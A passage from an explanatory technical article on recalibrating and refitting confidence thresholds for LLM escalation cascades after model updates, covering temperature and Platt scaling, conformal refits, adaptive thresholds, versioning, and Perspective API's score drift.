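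Matching the rate also assumes the old rate is still right. If the new model makes half as many errors, the system keeps making unnecessary escalations, and if it makes twice as many, more errors reach users. Operators should match the rate on saved requests rather than live ones. Otherwise, when live requests get harder and more of them need escalation, matching the old rate lowers the threshold and lets the extra errors through.

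### Rescaling the scores

An operator can instead leave the threshold alone and convert the new scores into calibrated probabilities. *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* argues for this because a calibrated score keeps its meaning, so the rest of the system doesn't have to change whenever a model does. This works only if the old threshold was also tuned on calibrated scores. If only 75% of the answers that the old model scored at 0.9 were right, a threshold of 0.9 becomes much stricter once a score of 0.9 means that 90% are right.

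Three common methods fit the conversion to labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The operator picks the T that gives the lowest average −log p for the true answers. In the doubling example, T = 2 undoes the update exactly.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to a score s:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)))

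Here a stretches or compresses the scale, and b shifts all the log-odds up or down.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It chooses the fitted values gᵢ that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)², where gᵢ never decreases as the score increases

with yᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose four equal groups of answers, from lowest to highest score, are right 60%, 80%, 70% and 95% of the time. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them at 75%. The new scores are 0.60, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95, and no threshold can now separate the middle groups.

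Apart from such ties, all three methods keep the scores in nearly the same order (for Platt scaling, this requires a positive a), so none can fix a bad ranking.

One temperature may not suit every kind of question. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that Laya, an open model that returns a probability for each option on a list, was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with 11 or more options but underconfident by 12 points on yes/no questions. Using a separate temperature for each type of question cut the average calibration error from 0.143 to 0.073. Among the questions with many options, 184 answers scored at least 0.99, but only 82.1% of them were right. Rescaling lowered their average score to 0.830.

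Rescaling can't recover information that rounding has removed. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Jev, a similar model whose API rounds probabilities to two decimals. In about three quarters of its answers, one option scored exactly 1.00 and the others 0. Temperature scaling can't change those scores, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) after rescaling doesn't prove that a threshold will work. *IDRAAK* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to detect changes of meaning in technical requirements, and Platt scaling cut ECE from as much as 0.464 to below 0.02. But a Platt fit with slope a = 0 would also bring ECE to about 0, by giving every answer the same score.

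If the scores are calibrated, the operator can calculate a threshold from costs. Brom shows that the cheapest rule accepts an answer when its score exceeds

1 − (cost of an escalation / cost of a wrong answer)

If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 0.95. It stays at 0.95 after a model change, provided the operator recalibrates the new scores and the costs stay the same.

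### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

An operator who wants 95% of accepted answers to be right can sweep a labelled check set and take the lowest threshold that reaches 95%. But this tends to pick a threshold that only just passes, often by luck. In Brom's tests, it broke its promised accuracy too often in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method called Learn then Test broke none. It works as follows:

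1. Start with a high threshold that still accepts enough labelled examples to test.
2. Count the accepted examples, n, and the right answers among them, c. Calculate the probability of getting at least c right if the true accuracy were only 95%.
3. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower one and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

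Resetting a threshold takes more examples when the target is stricter. Under a closely related rule, a threshold needs at least 58 accepted examples to support a promise of 95% accuracy, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%, even if every answer is right. With one wrong answer, the 95% target requires more than 90.

The guarantee also applies only to requests similar to those used for tuning. When Brom collected new test questions from outside the original data, Learn then Test failed to meet its guarantee in two of six cases. Thresholds tuned on Jev's answers in English met a 95% guarantee in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

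Refitting a threshold on very few labelled examples can appear to work. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a classifier that judges whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Where the share of "ready" cases had changed, a threshold refitted on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. But even the best threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by at most 2.8 percentage points. An operator should therefore compare a new threshold with a constant answer as well as with the old threshold.

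### Refitting a conformal threshold

To refit a conformal threshold, the operator scores the labelled examples with the new model and takes the same quantile as before. Shihab and colleagues score each example by −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true answer. With m examples and a tolerated miss rate α, the new threshold is the score at position

(m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

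when the scores run from lowest to highest. The table shows an invented refit with nine yes/no questions and a tolerated miss rate of 20%, after an update that doubles the logits. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8.

| Position | True answer's probability, old | Old score | True answer's probability, new | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.994 | 0.01 |
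| 3 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.988 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.970 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.941 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.869 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.692 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.308 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.030 | 3.50 |

The old threshold is 0.92, which keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.40. With the new model, it excludes the true answer to the eighth question as well as the ninth. The refitted threshold is 1.18, which keeps options with a probability of at least 0.308 and again includes the true answer to eight of the nine questions. A cascade that accepts an answer only when one option remains would accept an answer with a probability of 0.65 under the old threshold but not under the new one.

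Shihab and colleagues compared several repairs on Llama-3 8B after a mixed sequence of fine-tuning tasks, where the stale thresholds had lost the most coverage.

| Repair | Coverage loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None (stale threshold) | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the latest task only | 12.8 |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
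| A separate threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| A separate threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

Temperature scaling probably falls short because a single number fitted to all the scores may not put the 90% quantile in the right place. The pooled threshold falls short because it guarantees coverage only for the mix of tasks. With two equally common tasks, it could cover 98% of one and 82% of the other and still reach 90% overall. Shihab and colleagues prove that a task's shortfall can't exceed the total variation distance between that task and the mix, so the shortfall is small when tasks are alike.

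They also give a worst-case bound on the error from a small sample. With probability 1 − δ, coverage differs from its target by at most

√(ln(2 / δ) / (2m))

With 200 examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is √(3.69 / 400) = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points. The observed losses were much smaller.

| Examples per task | Worst-case bound at 95% confidence | Observed coverage loss |
|---|---|---|
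| 50 | 19.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 13.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 9.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 500 | 6.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.6 points |

The bound holds for every possible threshold at once, while the observed figures are averages at one threshold. At a 90% threshold, the sampling error from 200 examples has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. An operator should therefore plan for a miss of up to about 4 points (two standard deviations), rather than the observed average of 1.8 or the bound of 9.6.

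The examples must stay out of the model's training data, or the model will score them higher than new requests. More thresholds also require more labels. Guo and colleagues used 500 examples for each combination of task and tier in RouteNLP, which has 18 thresholds to refit across six tasks and three tiers that can escalate.

Refitting a conformal threshold restores its guarantee but not the quality of the score. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) added a conformal rule to a router and found that the router's AUROC did not change.

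### Thresholds that adjust continuously

Some methods move the threshold a little after every graded case instead of waiting for a refit. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It adjusts the miss rate used to set the next threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is a miss.

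Over a long enough run, the average miss rate approaches the target even if the model or the requests keep changing. With these settings, it is within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 graded cases. But the average can hide long periods with too many misses followed by periods with too few.

The method needs to know the true answer after each case. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (Si, Lee and Bastani, 2026) used a similar update to train a controller that decides when a larger model should take over a chain of reasoning. Checking every step exactly would have cost too much, so a language model graded the steps during training. Si and colleagues warn that noisy grades distort the update and often make the controller too cautious.

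#### When people grade only escalated cases

In many systems, people see and grade only the escalated cases. A threshold that adjusts to these grades can drift until the system escalates everything. In the invented cascade, the cheap model is wrong on 500 of the 7,000 requests it keeps and 1,500 of the 3,000 it escalates, so the error rate among graded requests is 50%. If the target is 10%, the update makes the system escalate more. Even when it escalates all 10,000 requests, the error rate among graded requests is still 20%.

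The opposite failure is harder to see. If an update raises scores so much that no cases escalate, the system receives no grades, so the threshold stops moving and every error reaches users.

Operators can avoid both problems by grading a random sample of accepted answers and weighting each grade by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, people grade all 3,000 escalated ones and find 1,500 errors, then grade a random 5% of the 7,000 accepted ones and find 25 errors in 350. Each graded accepted case counts 20 times, so the estimate is 1,500 + 500 = 2,000 errors in 10,000 requests, or 20%, which is the correct figure. Without weights, it would be 1,525 errors in 3,350 cases, or 46%.

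#### Refitting on a sliding window

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested a method that refits the threshold on a window of recent graded cases:

1. Group the recent cases by confidence and measure the accuracy of each group.
2. If a higher-confidence group is less accurate than a lower one, merge them into a group on which the system doesn't act.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest confidence where accuracy exceeds the target.

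Doku tested refitting on four blocks of 5,000 film ratings, not on language models. People's tastes changed over time. The confidence score was based on how many ratings the system had for each user and film. After the least confident 15% of predictions were removed, the average error was 1.032 with refitting and 1.028 without it.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block to learn from. In the other three, the two versions performed almost identically. The result is therefore stronger evidence that refitting didn't help than that it did harm. Doku argues that changing tastes had scrambled the order of the scores, which a new threshold can't fix. Disagreement among five models trained from different random starts was a better signal. Removing the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, whereas removing the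 25% with the lowest original scores raised it from 1.027 to 1.035.

*VX-One* (2026) refitted the scores of a network-attack detector from day to day. On a day when AUROC was 0.99, refitting cut calibration error from 0.127 to 0.029. On a day when AUROC was 0.56, the error fell only from 0.553 to 0.526. Poor ranking may not be the only reason for the smaller improvement, because the first refit used labels from the same day, while the second used labels from the day before, when the attack was of a different kind.

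Automatic refits can also worsen a model's probabilities. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks on adverts, recalibrating on a schedule did so in a third of 48 applications. Brom instead tested the threshold again in every time window, which kept the promised accuracy more often when a change had damaged the model. An operator can do both by fitting a new threshold on one set of recent cases and adopting it only if it passes a test on another.

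### Releasing a model and its threshold together

A threshold is safest when operators treat it as part of the model release and not as a separate setting. Talukder and Haque conclude from their tests of carried-over thresholds that calibrating each new model on held-out data is a requirement for deployment. The record stored with each threshold should include:

- the exact model version, numerical precision and quantization method
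- the prompt version, output format and sampling settings
- the formula for the score, including which tokens it uses
- the labelled check set, the target error rate and the expected escalation rate

When the system starts, it can compare this record with its current settings and reject a threshold that doesn't match. If engineers return to the old model, they should restore its threshold too.

Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, built some of this into ORES, a service that scored edits for signs of vandalism. According to Wikimedia's *new models coming to ores notes august 19th 2016* (2016), routine retraining changed the last part of a model's version number, while a new modelling method changed the middle part and could shift the probabilities more. The service also published test statistics for choosing thresholds. Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*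 describes tools that requested the threshold that would catch 90% of damaging edits. A tool that repeats this request after each release gets the new model's threshold automatically.

Before switching models, an operator can run the old and new ones side by side in a shadow test. The operator sets the new threshold on labelled examples, then checks the escalation rate and inspects the requests whose outcome changed. If the vendor keeps both models available for only two weeks, as Together AI does for some releases, the labelled examples have to be ready beforehand.

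A missing score should be treated as below the threshold, so the request goes to the stronger model or a person. It should never be recorded as a confidence of 0 or 1, because later code might average that value with real scores. A widespread failure to produce scores would escalate every request, so the system also needs an alarm on the number of missing scores and a limit on spending.

*SHIFT-JEV* keeps one threshold tested on ordinary data and another tested on simulated shifts, and uses the stricter of the two after an alarm signals possible drift. If no threshold passes its test, the model declines every request.

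### Did Perspective API protect its customers' thresholds?

Vendors could spare customers from resetting thresholds by rescaling each new model's scores to match the old scale. Shire and Kim describe a researcher named Berlin who does this for a security detector. At each release, he refits the scores on harmless examples so that a given threshold keeps the same false-alarm rate.

Google's Perspective API, which has scored the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1 since 2017, doesn't appear to have protected customers' thresholds in this way. A search found no statement from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, that it rescaled new models to preserve those thresholds. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw did normalize scores, using a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. But Jigsaw also retrained the model without pinned versions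 or a changelog.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which a later version rescored a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) detected a large change in May 2022, after which many comments scored much lower, and treated the service before and after that date as two different classifiers. Of its three ways to estimate how common toxic comments were, the one that used labelled comments to convert scores into probabilities handled the change best.

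According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for customers who move to another service. Before then, customers can score a sample of their own comments. Scoring the same sample with a replacement would let them choose a threshold that flags the same share of comments as the old one, but they would need labelled comments to check that it flags the right ones.

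### When no threshold works

If the scores no longer rank right answers above wrong ones, a cascade wastes money at any threshold. Suppose the scores in the invented cascade become random and the operator restores the 30% escalation rate. The cheap model is now right on 80% of the requests it keeps and the large model on 90% of the rest, so overall accuracy falls from 92% to 83% while the cost stays at 4 units. Sending every request straight to the large model gives 90% accuracy for 10 units, which is cheaper than running the cheap model first and then escalating everything.

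One remedy is to add a verifier, a second model that judges whether an answer is right. Another is to use a different signal, such as agreement among samples or consistency in the written analysis. An operator with access to a model's internal activations can also train a small classifier on them, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* did to predict which requests needed escalation. Each of these needs its own threshold and a new test of its ranking, because an update can change a verifier too.

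Brom proves that the input limits the accuracy of accepted answers, whatever signal is used. If a message is equally likely to concern billing or a technical fault, no model can be right more than half the time. Adding information, such as the customer's account history, can raise that limit, and so can merging categories that the system doesn't need to separate.

Until a new signal passes its tests, people can review the affected requests. If there are too many to review, the operator can prioritize those where an error would do the most harm, such as the largest refunds, because confidence no longer indicates where the errors are.
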